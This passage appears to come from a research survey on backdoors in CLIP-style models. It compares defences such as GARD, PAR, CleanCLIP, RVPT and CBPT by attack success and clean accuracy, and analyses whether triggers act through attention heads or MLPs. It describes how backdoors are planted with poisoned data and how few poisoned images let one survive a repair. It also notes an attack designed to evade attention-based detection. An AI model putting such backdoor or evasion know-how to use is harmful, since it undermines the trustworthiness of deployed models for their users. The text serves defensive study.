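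The repair gives stronger evidence, because after training with central patches, BadCLIP's trigger in the corner barely moved the image vector. The average cosine similarity between a photo's vectors with and without the trigger rose from 0.309 to 0.993. The size of the patches used for the repair did matter. With central 16×16 patches, the same size as the real trigger, BadCLIP still succeeded 6.64% of the time, while every larger size tested brought this below 1%.

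### Tuning prompts and leaving the weights alone

Fine-tuning millions of weights on a few thousand images can damage a model. Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning (RVPT) avoids this by freezing CLIP and training only its added inputs, 50 vectors in each of the later layers, which amount to 0.27% of CLIP's parameters. Training on clean images alone would not teach these vectors to suppress a trigger they never meet, so RVPT adds a loss that pushes the encoder away from its old features:

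$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{RVPT}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \frac{2}{L-D}\sum_{i}\sum_{d=D+1}^{L}\cos\big(c_i^d, \sigma_i^d\big)
$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss on labelled images. The vector $c_i^d$ is the state of the CLS token for image $i$ after layer $d$ with the prompts, and $\sigma_i^d$ is the token's state without them. $L$ is the number of layers, and the prompts start at layer $D$. The second term applies PAR's idea layer by layer.

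RVPT starts from perturbation resistivity, the cosine similarity between an image's vectors before and after a small change. Resistivity is much lower in CLIP's deeper layers than in a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet. The paper attributes this to CLIP encoding many details that no ImageNet class needs, which a trigger can exploit. RVPT tries to raise resistivity by discarding such details, whereas GARD raises it directly by training on the changes that lower it most.

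With 16 images per ImageNet class and a ViT-B/32, RVPT lowered the attack success rate from 82.69% to 0.05% for BadNets and from 99.83% to 2.76% for BadCLIP. The repaired model also correctly classified 53.90% of images with the BadCLIP trigger, compared with 4.25% after CleanCLIP and 55.34% for a model that never had the backdoor. Few other papers report this accuracy, although a model with a low attack success rate can still misclassify images with the trigger.

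Kong and colleagues' method, Class-wise Backdoor Prompt Tuning (CBPT), leaves the image encoder unchanged and alters only the text that CLIP compares with each image. It replaces the fixed words "a photo of a" with a separate set of learned vectors for each class. They based the method on a gap they saw between triggered images and real photos of the target class. If the two groups lie apart, the target's text vector can move so that it still matches the real photos but no longer matches the triggered ones.

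To find out where triggered images might lie, CBPT adds noise $\delta$ to each clean image $v$. It chooses the noise to minimise

$$
\cos\big(f(v+\delta), f(v)\big) - \cos\big(f(v+\delta), f(v_{\text{pos}})\big)
$$

which moves the image away from its original vector and towards $v_{\text{pos}}$, a clean photo from a suspected target class. CBPT then tunes the text vectors so that the noisy image no longer matches that class, and uses clean images to preserve ordinary accuracy. On a ResNet-50, this lowered the success rate from 96.51% to 0.08% for BadNets and from 98.81% to 0.54% for BadCLIP.

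It isn't obvious why this works so well. For each clean image, CBPT treats the best-matching incorrect class as the suspected target. For a photo of a terrier, that is probably another breed of dog, and only rarely the attacker's target. The noise may still end up in the backdoor's region, or the tuning may move all the text vectors enough to break the match. Testing with randomly chosen target classes could help separate the two explanations.

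Freezing the weights also leaves the backdoor in them, so it returns if someone copies an RVPT model without its prompts. The prompts also slow the model down. A ViT-B/32 normally processes 50 tokens, including the CLS token, so adding 50 prompt tokens doubles the number in every layer that has them. CBPT doesn't add this delay, but it protects only comparisons with the text vectors it has tuned. The image encoder still produces the same embeddings for triggered images, so someone who searches for images with free text, or connects the encoder to a model like LLaVA, gets no protection. RVPT does change the image encoder's output, and in a test with LLaVA it reduced the share of triggered images whose descriptions mentioned the target from 95.12% to 0%.

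### How the repairs compare

Wang and colleagues applied five repairs to the same backdoored ViT-B/32 models. These are the attack success rates, in percent, for the three attacks with a local trigger:

| Repair | BadNets | BadCLIP | BadEncoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.92 | 99.94 | 99.38 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 44.09 | 89.61 | 0.12 |
| CleanCLIP | 31.46 | 77.48 | 0.04 |
| PAR | 41.16 | 19.59 | 0.07 |
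| InverTune | 6.10 | 4.70 | 0.49 |
| GARD | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.05 |

The two methods that search for a weakness do far better on BadNets and BadCLIP than those that only fine-tune on clean data, but part of this ranking depends on the encoder. On a ResNet-50, PAR left attack success rates of 0.97% for BadNets and 2.50% for BadCLIP, lower than InverTune's 5.61% and 6.06%. GARD ranked first on both attacks with that encoder too.

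Results also depend on the task. In a retrieval test with the ViT-B/32, CleanCLIP and PAR both cut the BadNets patch's attack success rate to below 2%, close to GARD's 0.66%. Against BadCLIP, both left the rate above 99%, while InverTune reduced it to 2.74% and GARD to 1.88%.

Wang and colleagues, who developed GARD, ran this comparison, and their settings may have put some competing methods at a disadvantage. For PAR, they followed InverTune's settings, with a peak learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$. *Perturb and Recover* starts at $3\times10^{-5}$, six times higher, because the method has to change the model a lot. It reports an attack success rate of 0.1% for a BadNets patch on this encoder, where Wang and colleagues found 41.16%. The patches also differed (random noise in one test and plain yellow in the other), so the learning rate may not explain the whole gap.

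Published results for CleanCLIP show how much such details matter. Five teams tested it on a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 and reported these attack success rates after the repair:

| Test by | BadNets | BadCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Xun and colleagues | 1.88 | 69.87 |
| Sun and colleagues | 4.62 | 75.17 |
| *Perturb and Recover* | 14.5 | 40.1 |
| Kong and colleagues | 19.4 | 94.44 |
| Wang and colleagues | 21.95 | 19.97 |

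The tests by Xun and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues used the same number of clean pairs, batch size, learning rate and number of passes, but their results differ by 20 points on BadNets and, in the opposite direction, by 50 points on BadCLIP. The attacks had different targets (for BadCLIP, "banana" in one test and "mushroom" in the other) and probably different patches. A method's success rate in one paper is therefore a poor predictor of its success against another version of the same attack. GARD's lead over CleanCLIP on BadCLIP is large in both of Wang and colleagues' tests, but its lead of a few points over InverTune is smaller than the variation between laboratories. An independent test that ran each method with its best settings would be more convincing.

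### How clean the clean images have to be

All these repairs assume that the defender's own images are free of the trigger. Wang and colleagues tested GARD without this assumption by adding images with the BadCLIP trigger and the target's label to the 20,000 clean ones. One such image raised the attack's success rate after repair from 0.82% to 19.03%, two raised it to 68.68%, and twenty raised it to 98.80%.

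Carlini and Terzis needed 300 poisoned images for a new backdoor to succeed half the time. Here two are enough, because the backdoor already exists and training only has to preserve it. GARD may even help preserve it, because the method treats the vector of every image in its data set as correct and so trains the model to keep a poisoned image's false vector stable under disturbance. PAR may be less fragile, since *Perturb and Recover* reports that it still works when the clean set contains a small amount of poisoned data.

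A defender can check a small data set by looking at the images. At five seconds each, one person could check 20,000 images in about 28 hours, and a visible patch in a corner should be easy to notice. The data also doesn't need to include pictures of the target. When Wang and colleagues removed all 20 photos of mushrooms, the target class, GARD still lowered BadCLIP's success rate to 0.03%.

Checking whether a repair has worked is harder. Researchers measure the attack's success rate with the real trigger, which the defender doesn't have. A defender therefore can't tell whether PAR's threshold was high enough or whether CleanerCLIP altered enough captions. InverTune helps more because it reconstructs a trigger that the defender can paste on clean images before and after the repair. But if the reconstruction is wrong, the repaired model could pass that test and still respond to the real trigger.

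## Whether attention is the route by which a local trigger works

An attention regulariser removes the cause of a backdoor only if the patch controls the image vector by drawing attention to itself. The model could also have learned to respond to the patch in some other way, with the extra attention as a by-product. In that case, the regulariser would reduce the extra attention, but training could keep the backdoor in another form.

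In a vision transformer, a patch can influence the CLS token only through attention, so the dispute is about whether the trigger needs an unusually large attention weight. A trigger could work at an ordinary weight if its value vector moves the image embedding strongly towards the target. A regulariser that only lowers attention weights would hardly affect such a trigger.

### Splitting the image vector into contributions

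Each layer of a vision transformer adds its output to the vectors it receives instead of replacing them. The final CLS vector is therefore the sum of everything the layers have added along the way. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) used this fact to trace CLIP's image vector back to individual components. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) gives the sum, which in simplified notation is

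$$
z = s + \sum_{l} m_l + \sum_{l,h,t} c_{l,h,t}
$$

Here $z$ is the final CLS vector, $s$ is the CLS token's starting vector, $m_l$ is what the MLP in layer $l$ adds, and $c_{l,h,t}$ is what attention head $h$ in layer $l$ adds from token $t$. A ViT-B/16 has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and 197 tokens, so the last sum has 28,368 terms. Adding up the terms for one head, layer or image position gives its total contribution.

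CLIP's final image vector is a sum of contributions from the model's components. CLIP rescales this vector and maps it into the space that images and captions share. Once the scaling factors for an image are fixed, both steps can be applied to each contribution separately. The image's similarity with a caption is therefore also a sum of contributions, so one can see which components changed the model's answer.

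Take the earlier invented example, in which a photo of a dog has similarity 0.28 with the dog sentence and 0.20 with the boat sentence, and a trigger raises the second number to 0.30. The difference between "boat" and "dog" goes from −0.08 to 0.02. It might break down like this:

| Source of the contribution | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Starting vector and MLPs | −0.02 | −0.02 |
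| Heads before the last layer | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Last-layer heads, tokens showing the dog | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Last-layer heads, token in the corner | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Total | −0.08 | 0.02 |

In this example, the MLPs do not contribute directly to the attack. The patch adds 0.08 through the last layer's heads. It also somewhat reduces the influence of the dog's tokens, because attention weights sum to 1 and the patch takes a share of them.

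The method counts only direct contributions. Suppose an MLP in the eighth layer turns the patch's token into a strong signal for "boat", and a head in the last layer passes this signal to the CLS token. The whole effect then counts as the head's, although the attack would fail without the MLP. Information also mixes between tokens as they pass through the layers, so a late contribution from the corner position can include information from elsewhere in the image.

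Comparing the contributions with texts also gives a rough idea of what each head does. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* lists "Image with five subjects" and "Image with a trio of friends" among the best-matching texts for one head in a large CLIP model. That head seems to respond to the number of people in a photo.

### Heads for patches, MLPs for whole-image triggers

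Contrastive training changes both encoders, so we need to know that the backdoor is in the image encoder before asking which part of that encoder the trigger uses. *Beyond Native Success* (2026) tested this by combining the encoders of clean and backdoored models. The attack succeeded 99.93% of the time with BadCLIP's image encoder and a clean text encoder, but only 9.94% of the time with a clean image encoder and BadCLIP's text encoder, about the same as with two clean encoders (9.92%). An attack designed to corrupt the text encoder gave the opposite pattern, so the test can distinguish a backdoor in the image encoder from one in the text encoder.

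He and colleagues then decomposed the image encoder's vectors for triggered images. They found that patch triggers mainly affect attention heads, while triggers spread over the whole image mainly affect MLPs. The affected heads are concentrated in the last layer, and the affected MLPs are scattered over several late layers. Some heads in the last layer are unaffected and keep their usual roles, such as registering colour or location.

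*Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) describes a similar change in a larger model. It fine-tuned two classifiers built on CLIP ViT-L/14, one on clean CIFAR-10 images and one on images poisoned with BadNets. Adding the trigger hardly changed the concepts that the attention heads picked up in the clean classifier, but it greatly changed some of them in the backdoored one.

The way a transformer combines tokens may explain why local and global triggers differ. A patch occupies only one or a few tokens, so attention has to give those tokens enough weight to influence the CLS token. A faint pattern across the whole image is present in every token, so it reaches the CLS token however attention weights them, and the MLPs can then turn it into a signal for the target. This is only a plausible reading of the result, but it would explain why an attention penalty might work better against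 patches than against global triggers.

He and colleagues propose two kinds of defence that work while the model processes an image. One detects affected heads and repairs their contributions to the image vector. The other rejects an image if too many heads are affected. They report that the defences were effective in experiments.

The two defences provide different evidence about the mechanism. Rejecting images can work even if the changes in the heads are only a side effect of the backdoor, as long as they reliably indicate a trigger. Repair can restore the right answer only if the heads carry the trigger's influence. In the numerical example, returning the last layer's heads to their clean contributions brings the difference between "boat" and "dog" back to −0.08, whereas repairing the MLPs would leave it at 0.02. Since some heads keep their normal roles, a defender can repair the affected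 ones without discarding everything the last layer adds.

The concentration in the last layer may not be specific to backdoors. The last few attention layers also have a large direct effect on CLIP's image vector for clean images, as *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* notes, so replacing the dog in a photo with a real boat should also show up mainly there. Testing whether the pattern is specific to backdoors would require comparing the trigger with ordinary changes of this kind. The contrast between patches and global triggers is harder to dismiss, because the same method gave different results for the two.

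A successful repair of the heads would show only that the trigger's influence passes through certain heads. A head's output combines attention weights with value vectors, and the repair changes the combination, so it would not show that the trigger works through the attention weights, which is the assumption an attention regulariser is based on.

### A proof for a single attention head

Wang and Arora (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism*, prove that a backdoor can work by changing which tokens a model selects. Their model has one attention head, no MLP and only two classes. It computes

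$$
f(X) = \nu^\top X^\top\, \mathbb{S}(X W p)
$$

where the rows of $X$ are the $T$ token vectors and $p$ is an extra learned token that plays the role of CLS. The matrix $W$ combines the query and key maps, $\mathbb{S}$ is the softmax that produces the attention weights, and $\nu$ turns the weighted sum of tokens into a score. The sign of the score is the predicted class, $+1$ or $-1$.

In a clean example with label $y$, some tokens contain the signal $\mu_y$ plus noise, and the others contain only noise. The attacker replaces some of the noise tokens with $\alpha\,\tilde\mu_{-y}$ and flips the label. The trigger $\tilde\mu$ has the same length as the true signal before $\alpha$ scales it. The attacker leaves the signal tokens unchanged, much as a patch over a corner of the background leaves a dog in the picture visible.

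The theorem requires that the trigger be strong enough for the model to select and that the share $\beta$ of poisoned examples be small enough not to disrupt ordinary learning. Under these conditions and some assumptions about the course of training, gradient descent fits all the training examples, including the poisoned ones. With high probability, the trained model then classifies new clean examples correctly and new triggered ones incorrectly.

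Three experiments on synthetic data, each with one signal token and one trigger token per poisoned example, show both limits:

| Trigger strength $\alpha$ | Poisoned share $\beta$ | Accuracy on clean inputs | Accuracy on triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 40% | 69.1% | 0% |

The attack failed completely when the trigger was no stronger than the true signal. When too many examples were poisoned, it succeeded but lowered accuracy on clean inputs, which would alert the user.

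The proof shows that token selection is enough to produce a backdoor, but not that CLIP's backdoors work this way, because the model it analyzes has no MLPs that could offer another route. Wang and Arora's notation also suggests that training changes only $p$, with $W$ and $\nu$ fixed. If so, the model could learn the backdoor only by changing which tokens it attends to.

The strength condition is also hard to apply to CLIP. In one combination that satisfies the theorem, the trigger strength $\alpha$ grows in proportion to the number of tokens and the poisoned share $\beta$ shrinks with the square of that number. Going from the 50 tokens of a ViT-B/32 to the 197 of a ViT-B/16 would make the trigger about four times as strong and the poisoned share about a sixteenth as large. But a vision transformer rescales every token's vector before each attention step, which limits how far one token can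 exceed its neighbours. CLIP also learns from captions, whereas the theorem assumes two labels. The theorem is best read as precisely describing one possible mechanism.

### Evidence that complicates the claim

Semantic Shield, which penalises attention to image regions that match no knowledge element, reduced Hit@1 to zero for both WaNet and BPP. A penalty on attention should do little against these global triggers if they work mainly through MLPs, so He and colleagues' division between local and global triggers may be too sharp. But Ishmam and Thomas used the full method, which also gives less weight to poorly matched image-caption pairs. A photo of a dog with a caption about a boat is a poor match whether the trigger is a patch or a slight warp, so the weighting alone could have stopped these attacks. The result is therefore weak evidence about attention unless the attention loss also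 reduces Hit@1 to zero without the weighting.

*BackdoorIDS*, the detector that masks an image step by step, attributes "attention hijacking" to both local and global triggers. However, it tracks the encoder's output vector, and it also works on convolutional encoders without attention layers. "Attention" here means influence over the output, so the finding doesn't conflict with a division between attention heads and MLPs. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did measure attention weights, in generative models that answer questions about images. It found that patches and global triggers both draw attention from the text prompt to the image. CLIP's image encoder has no text prompt, so a trigger can't work in quite that way there.

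Patch backdoors work in ResNets, whose main layers combine neighbouring regions by convolution, with no attention between image tokens. With a ResNet-50 and no defence, Wang and colleagues measured attack success rates of 99.47% for BadNets and 99.38% for BadCLIP, almost as high as with a ViT-B/32. A patch backdoor can therefore form without the attention between tokens that a regulariser for vision transformers would constrain.

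CLIP's ResNets do use attention in their final pooling step, though. As *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) shows, this makes the image vector a sum over heads and locations:

$$
\text{image vector} = \sum_{h,i} a_{h,i}\, z_i\, W_h
$$

where $z_i$ is the feature vector at location $i$, $a_{h,i}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives it, and $W_h$ combines the head's value and output maps. The sum also includes the class token. A trigger could still win a large weight at this stage, and the same decomposition by head and location could reveal whether it does. But attention is not necessary for patch backdoors in general. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg planted theirs in convolutional classifiers in 2017, three years before the vision transformer appeared.

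GARD's results support the division between local and global triggers without measuring attention at all. GARD trains a backdoored model to ignore two kinds of disturbance, a faint change to the whole image and a patch in the centre. Wang and colleagues removed each loss in turn on a ViT-B/32 and obtained these attack success rates, in percent:

| Losses used in the repair | BadCLIP (patch) | BadVision (whole image) |
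|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss only | 99.90 | 73.87 |
| Contrastive and whole-image losses | 99.84 | 0.97 |
| Contrastive and patch losses | 0.31 | 36.63 |
| All three | 0.82 | 0.63 |

Training against whole-image changes had essentially no effect on BadCLIP, which uses a patch as its trigger. Training against patches did partly work on BadVision, whose trigger covers the whole image, and roughly halved its success rate. The two attacks differ in more than the shape of their triggers, so Wang and colleagues gave BadCLIP a whole-image trigger and kept its target and other settings. Optimising a patch to expose the target, as in InverTune, then identified the wrong class, so the shape of the trigger matters by itself.

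However, this division doesn't necessarily come from attention. GARD updates the whole model and doesn't show which components the repair changed. A model may simply be robust to the kind of disturbance it was trained on.

### Attention maps and interventions

An attention map shows how much weight each token receives, but not what the token's value vector adds or what later layers do with it. High attention on the patch could therefore be either a cause or a symptom of the backdoor. Ishmam and Thomas publish maps in which the poisoned model attends to the patch and the defended model doesn't. Their loss trains attention directly, so one would expect this difference if the loss works as intended. The maps would look much the same if the weighting had prevented the backdoor and the model therefore didn't learn to attend to the patch.

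Researchers can test whether an attack depends on one part of a model by changing that part and checking whether the attack still works. One example involves typographic attacks on CLIP, which are not backdoors. In these attacks, someone writes a misleading word on an object, and the model classifies the word instead of the object. *Dyslexify* disables a selected set of attention heads, which improves performance on typographic ImageNet-100 images by up to 22.06% and lowers accuracy on ordinary ones by less than 1%. A small local pattern can therefore influence CLIP through a limited set of heads, even without poisoned training data.

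Disabling a head removes everything it contributes, including the value vectors it passes on. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) runs a more specific test on the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, replacing a head's attention with a uniform pattern. The head still passes information on but can no longer attend more to the trigger than to other tokens. Doing this to individual heads in the most important layers lowered attack success by 38.2% to 60.2%, depending on the trigger. Zhang and colleagues made attention to the image uniform in LLaVA, and the backdoor stopped working although the patch was still visible.

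For CLIP-style training, the closest evidence comes from the adaptive attack on DetectViT, which mostly failed when the attacker trained the model to keep both attention scores normal. This suggests that the backdoor depended on abnormal attention, but the extra loss term could also have made the backdoor harder to learn for unrelated reasons. *Attention-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Wang et al., 2025) reports an effective backdoor designed to evade attention-based inspection, which suggests that abnormal attention is not always necessary.

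### An experiment that would separate cause from symptom

The deciding test has to change attention weights without changing the value vectors. An invented example shows why the choice of intervention matters. Two patches each add 0.08 to the difference between "boat" and "dog", one through a large attention weight and the other through a strong value vector:

| | Large attention weight | Strong value vector |
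|---|---|---|
| Attention weight on the patch | 0.40 | 0.005 |
| Push towards "boat" per unit of attention | 0.20 | 16 |
| Contribution of the patch | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Contribution at an even attention weight (0.005) | 0.001 | 0.08 |
| Contribution with the token removed | 0 | 0 |

Removing the patch's token amounts to covering up the trigger. It stops both attacks, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Zhang and colleagues found that suppressing the most attended tokens stopped the attack, and they treat this similar result as proof that attention is the cause. Their test with uniform attention is better evidence because it leaves the trigger's token in place.

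A push of 16 looks implausibly large for one head, but several heads could produce it together. If all 144 heads of a ViT-B/16 contributed equally, each would need a push of only about 0.11. He and colleagues found that the affected heads are concentrated in the last layer, which makes such an even spread less likely. If only that layer's 12 heads contributed, each would need a push of about 1.3, more than six times the value in the large-attention case. The finding therefore favours a large attention weight, though it doesn't rule out the alternative.

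A researcher could test this on a backdoored CLIP model by running each photo with and without the patch and recording the attention weights in every layer. A third run would use the triggered photo with the clean photo's attention weights, while the model computed the value vectors as usual. If attack success fell from nearly 100% to nearly zero, the backdoor would depend on the change in attention, but if it stayed high, the change would be a side effect. A global trigger would serve as a comparison, since He and colleagues' division predicts a much smaller effect there. The reverse swap, applying the triggered photo's attention weights to the clean photo, would show whether the change in attention is enough to produce the target without the trigger's value vectors.

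Even a clear result would only explain a backdoor that formed without constraints. A regulariser acts during training, when the loss can still fall in another way, for example by strengthening the trigger's value vector across many heads. A second experiment would therefore train several models on the same poisoned data, some with the attention penalty and some with an equally strong penalty on randomly chosen regions. Neither group would use caption weighting or knowledge-element alignment. The random penalty matters because Semantic Shield's attention loss also weakened an attack that had no trigger, so lower attack success wouldn't by itself show that the defence worked by making the model ignore the patch. If attention to the patch stayed low throughout training and the attack still succeeded, the backdoor would be using a route that the penalty doesn't block.

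## How much clean accuracy robustness costs

A defense that stops a model from responding to a trigger may also stop it from responding to details its users care about. In a ViT-B/16, a 16×16 patch can fill one image token, and so can a distant bird, a road sign or the number on the front of a bus.

GARD shows how clean accuracy could fall, because it trains the encoder to give a photo the same vector with or without a disruptive 32×32 patch over its centre. In a ViT-B/32, that patch replaces exactly the middle token of the 49 image tokens. The encoder might learn to discount only strange textures there and still notice a bird, but this training objective doesn't require it to tell them apart. The contrastive loss on clean pairs protects what the captions mention, and GARD's captions name only the class, as in "a photo of a mushroom".

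Semantic Shield carries a similar risk. It takes its knowledge elements from the caption, so a background sign that the caption doesn't mention may match none of them. The attention penalty would then treat the sign like a trigger.

Altering training images can also do damage. *Perturb and Recover* points out that flipping a photo makes a caption about left and right false, and that recolouring it does the same to a caption about colours. CleanCLIP and RoCLIP both train on images altered in such ways.

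Fine-tuning by itself also lowers clean accuracy. CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs, while a repair typically uses a few hundred thousand, so it changes weights that also encode subjects missing from the smaller set. In *Perturb and Recover*, applying the paper's method, PAR, to an unpoisoned ResNet-50 CLIP lowered ImageNet accuracy from 59.6% to 54.3% and COCO retrieval accuracy from 72.8% to 70.0%.

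### Reading the two numbers together

A defence clearly beats another only if it has both higher clean accuracy (CA) and a lower attack success rate (ASR). *Perturb and Recover* gives these percentages for a BadNets patch of random noise on a ResNet-50:

| Defence | CA | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 99.2 |
| RoCLIP | 47.4 | 75.1 |
| CleanCLIP | 53.0 | 14.2 |
| PAR | 53.3 | 6.3 |

RoCLIP loses the most accuracy, ten points, and also stops the fewest attacks, with three quarters still succeeding. However, the test doesn't suit RoCLIP, which is designed for training from scratch, because the test used it to fine-tune an existing model on data that still contained the poisoned pairs.

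CleanCLIP and PAR are effectively tied on accuracy. In three repeated runs against each of three other attacks, PAR's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.6 points, so a gap of 0.3 means nothing. Its ASR varied more, with a standard deviation of up to 6.1 points, which makes even the eight-point lead over CleanCLIP less certain than it looks. (The paper's main results give CleanCLIP's ASR as 14.5%, not 14.2%.)

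The table also understates the total loss, because the attack had already lowered accuracy from 59.6% to 57.5%. For someone choosing between a repaired model and a clean one, the relevant loss with PAR is 6.3 points rather than 4.2.

Whether PAR is worth losing 4.2 points of clean accuracy depends on how often triggers appear and how much harm they do. If one image in a thousand carries the trigger, PAR causes about 42 additional ordinary mistakes per thousand images and prevents about 0.93 successful attacks. It is therefore worthwhile if one successful attack does more harm than about 45 ordinary mistakes, which is more plausible for a system that screens for weapons than for one that sorts holiday photos.

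### What Semantic Shield costs

Ishmam and Thomas measure usefulness by retrieval on clean images instead of ImageNet accuracy. Their measure is Recall@10, the share of queries for which a correct match is among the top ten results. These are the percentages for finding a caption that fits a given image:

| Attack on the training data | COCO, no defence | COCO, Semantic Shield | Flickr30k, no defence | Flickr30k, Semantic Shield |
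|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 81.58 | 79.46 | 68.07 | 70.23 |
| BPP | 77.44 | 77.78 | 68.79 | 65.66 |
| WaNet | 78.74 | 78.45 | 69.86 | 68.87 |
| False captions, one pair of classes | 80.16 | 79.67 | 71.06 | 68.45 |
| False captions, two pairs of classes | 81.12 | 80.0 | 68.14 | 62.12 |

For the patch trigger, the defence lowers clean accuracy by about two points on COCO and raises it by about two on Flickr30k. The gain is probably chance, because Flickr30k has only about 3,200 test images, which gives each figure a margin of about 1.6 points from sampling error alone. The undefended models also range from 68.07% to 71.06%, although they all trained on nearly the same data. Only the six-point drop in the last row is clearly too large to be explained by such variation, and that attack uses no trigger.

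The attention loss without caption weighting gives 79.20% on COCO and 70.0% on Flickr30k under the patch attack, almost the same as the full method. On these two datasets, penalising attention appears to reduce clean accuracy only slightly.

RoCLIP does much worse in the same comparison. In Ishmam and Thomas's re-implementation, its Recall@10 under the patch attack is 56.21% on COCO and 43.12% on Flickr30k, about 25 points below the undefended model on each. *Perturb and Recover* also tested RoCLIP on COCO captions, starting from a trained CLIP and counting the top five results, and found a drop of only seven points, from 73.3% to 66.4%. The apparent losses from these two adaptations differ by 18 points, so neither figure should be treated as RoCLIP's loss in general.

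Recall@10 is also a lenient measure, since a model can lose fine detail and still place a correct caption in the top ten. PAR's results on COCO show a larger relative loss at a stricter cut-off. Under the BadNets attack, the share of images with a correct caption in the top five fell from 73.3% to 70.5%, a relative loss of 4%, while the share with a correct caption in first place fell from 47.9% to 44.4%, a relative loss of 7%.

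### Repairing and testing on the same thousand classes

GARD appears to reduce clean accuracy only slightly on a ViT-B/32. In Wang and colleagues' tests, repairing the BadNets model with GARD lowers accuracy from 60.03% to 59.36%, while CleanCLIP lowers it to 54.91%. But GARD has an advantage on this test because it trains on 20,000 labelled ImageNet photos, and the test uses other photos from the same thousand classes. CleanCLIP trains on captioned web images from CC3M.

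Wang and colleagues' ablation makes it possible to separate the effect of the data from the effect of the defence. Let $A_0$ be the accuracy before repair, $A_{\text{ft}}$ the accuracy after plain fine-tuning on the same data, and $A_{\text{d}}$ the accuracy after the full defence. Then

$$
A_0 - A_{\text{d}} = (A_0 - A_{\text{ft}}) + (A_{\text{ft}} - A_{\text{d}})
$$

The first bracket is the loss from fine-tuning on that data, and the second is the extra loss from the defence. For the BadCLIP model, which starts at 60.58%, the losses in percentage points are:

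| Repair | Data | Loss from fine-tuning | Extra loss from the defence | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleanCLIP | 500,000 CC3M pairs | 3.59 | 2.21 | 5.80 |
| PAR | 500,000 CC3M pairs | 3.59 | 3.29 | 6.88 |
| GARD | 20,000 ImageNet photos | −2.08 | 1.65 | −0.43 |

Plain fine-tuning on the ImageNet photos raises accuracy to 62.66%, while the full GARD method reaches 61.01%. GARD therefore leaves the model slightly more accurate than before the repair, but 1.65 points less accurate than plain fine-tuning does. For BadVision, GARD's reported loss is 0.91 points, and the extra loss from the defence is 3.00 points.

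By this measure, GARD still loses the least clean accuracy of the three on BadCLIP, but its lead over CleanCLIP shrinks from 6.2 points to 0.6. That lead is uncertain because the defences used different data, and PAR also used different learning rates from plain fine-tuning.

On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, GARD lowers clean accuracy by 5.59 points for BadNets, 6.20 for Blended and 5.67 for SIG. For BadVision, accuracy rises by 2.81 points, but only because the attack had lowered it to 51.16%. *Perturb and Recover* reports 59.6% for a clean ResNet-50, and GARD's six repaired models are 3.8 to 6.8 points below that. Wang and colleagues call this "competitive clean accuracy", which is fair compared with the other repairs, but the loss is not small.

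A retrieval test gives a very different ranking. ImageNet photos have no natural captions, so Wang and colleagues trained GARD on 20,000 CC3M pairs for this test. Averaged over the six attacks on a ViT-B/32, their results imply these losses relative to the undefended models, in percentage points:

| Repair | Loss on ImageNet | Loss in retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| CleanCLIP | 5.8 | 1.6 |
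| PAR | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| InverTune | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| GARD | 1.0 | 3.8 |

GARD loses the least clean accuracy on ImageNet but the most on retrieval. A third of its retrieval loss comes from one attack, SIG, for which accuracy fell from 81.12% to 73.45%. But CleanCLIP retrieves more accurately than GARD after all six attacks, whereas GARD is more accurate on ImageNet after all six. GARD had a twenty-fifth as many image-text pairs as CleanCLIP in the retrieval test, which may explain part of the reversal. InverTune loses little accuracy on either test, as one would expect from a method that tunes only selected neurons.

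*Perturb and Recover* also reports cases where ImageNet accuracy and COCO retrieval favor different repairs. When PAR repaired a ViT-B/32 with 250,000 synthetic pairs instead of real ones, ImageNet accuracy was lower (50.0% instead of 54.4%), but COCO retrieval was slightly better (71.0% instead of 69.5%). After a text-watermark attack on SigLIP, a related model with a different training loss, PAR beat CleanCLIP on ImageNet by 69.3% to 68.4% but scored lower on COCO, at 72.7% against 79.9%. The poisoned model scored 85.1% on COCO, so choosing PAR for its ImageNet accuracy would mean losing over 12 points in retrieval.

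### How settings move a defence along the curve

Most defences have a setting that exchanges accuracy for protection, so a single pair of numbers shows just one point on a curve. *Perturb and Recover* traces part of CleanCLIP's curve by varying the learning rate. The model is a ResNet-50, and the trigger is a 16×16 patch of coloured stripes, which is harder to remove than random noise. Each run makes five passes through the data with a batch size of 256:

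| CleanCLIP learning rate | CA | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| $1\times10^{-5}$ | 55.5 | 89.1 |
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 53.0 | 62.3 |
| $3\times10^{-5}$ | 49.8 | 16.8 |

Depending on the learning rate, CleanCLIP either loses little clean accuracy and is useless as a defense, or loses a lot and is fairly effective. The paper uses the middle setting for its comparisons and reports a clean accuracy of 53.0% and an attack success rate of 42.4% for PAR on the same model. Its opening figure swaps these two PAR values. PAR is better at equal clean accuracy, but CleanCLIP stops more attacks at its highest learning rate.

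Some settings also reduce the attack success rate (ASR) less than others for about the same loss of accuracy. Ten passes at the middle learning rate give almost the same accuracy as five at the highest, 49.7% against 49.8%, but leave the ASR at 33.0% instead of 16.8%.

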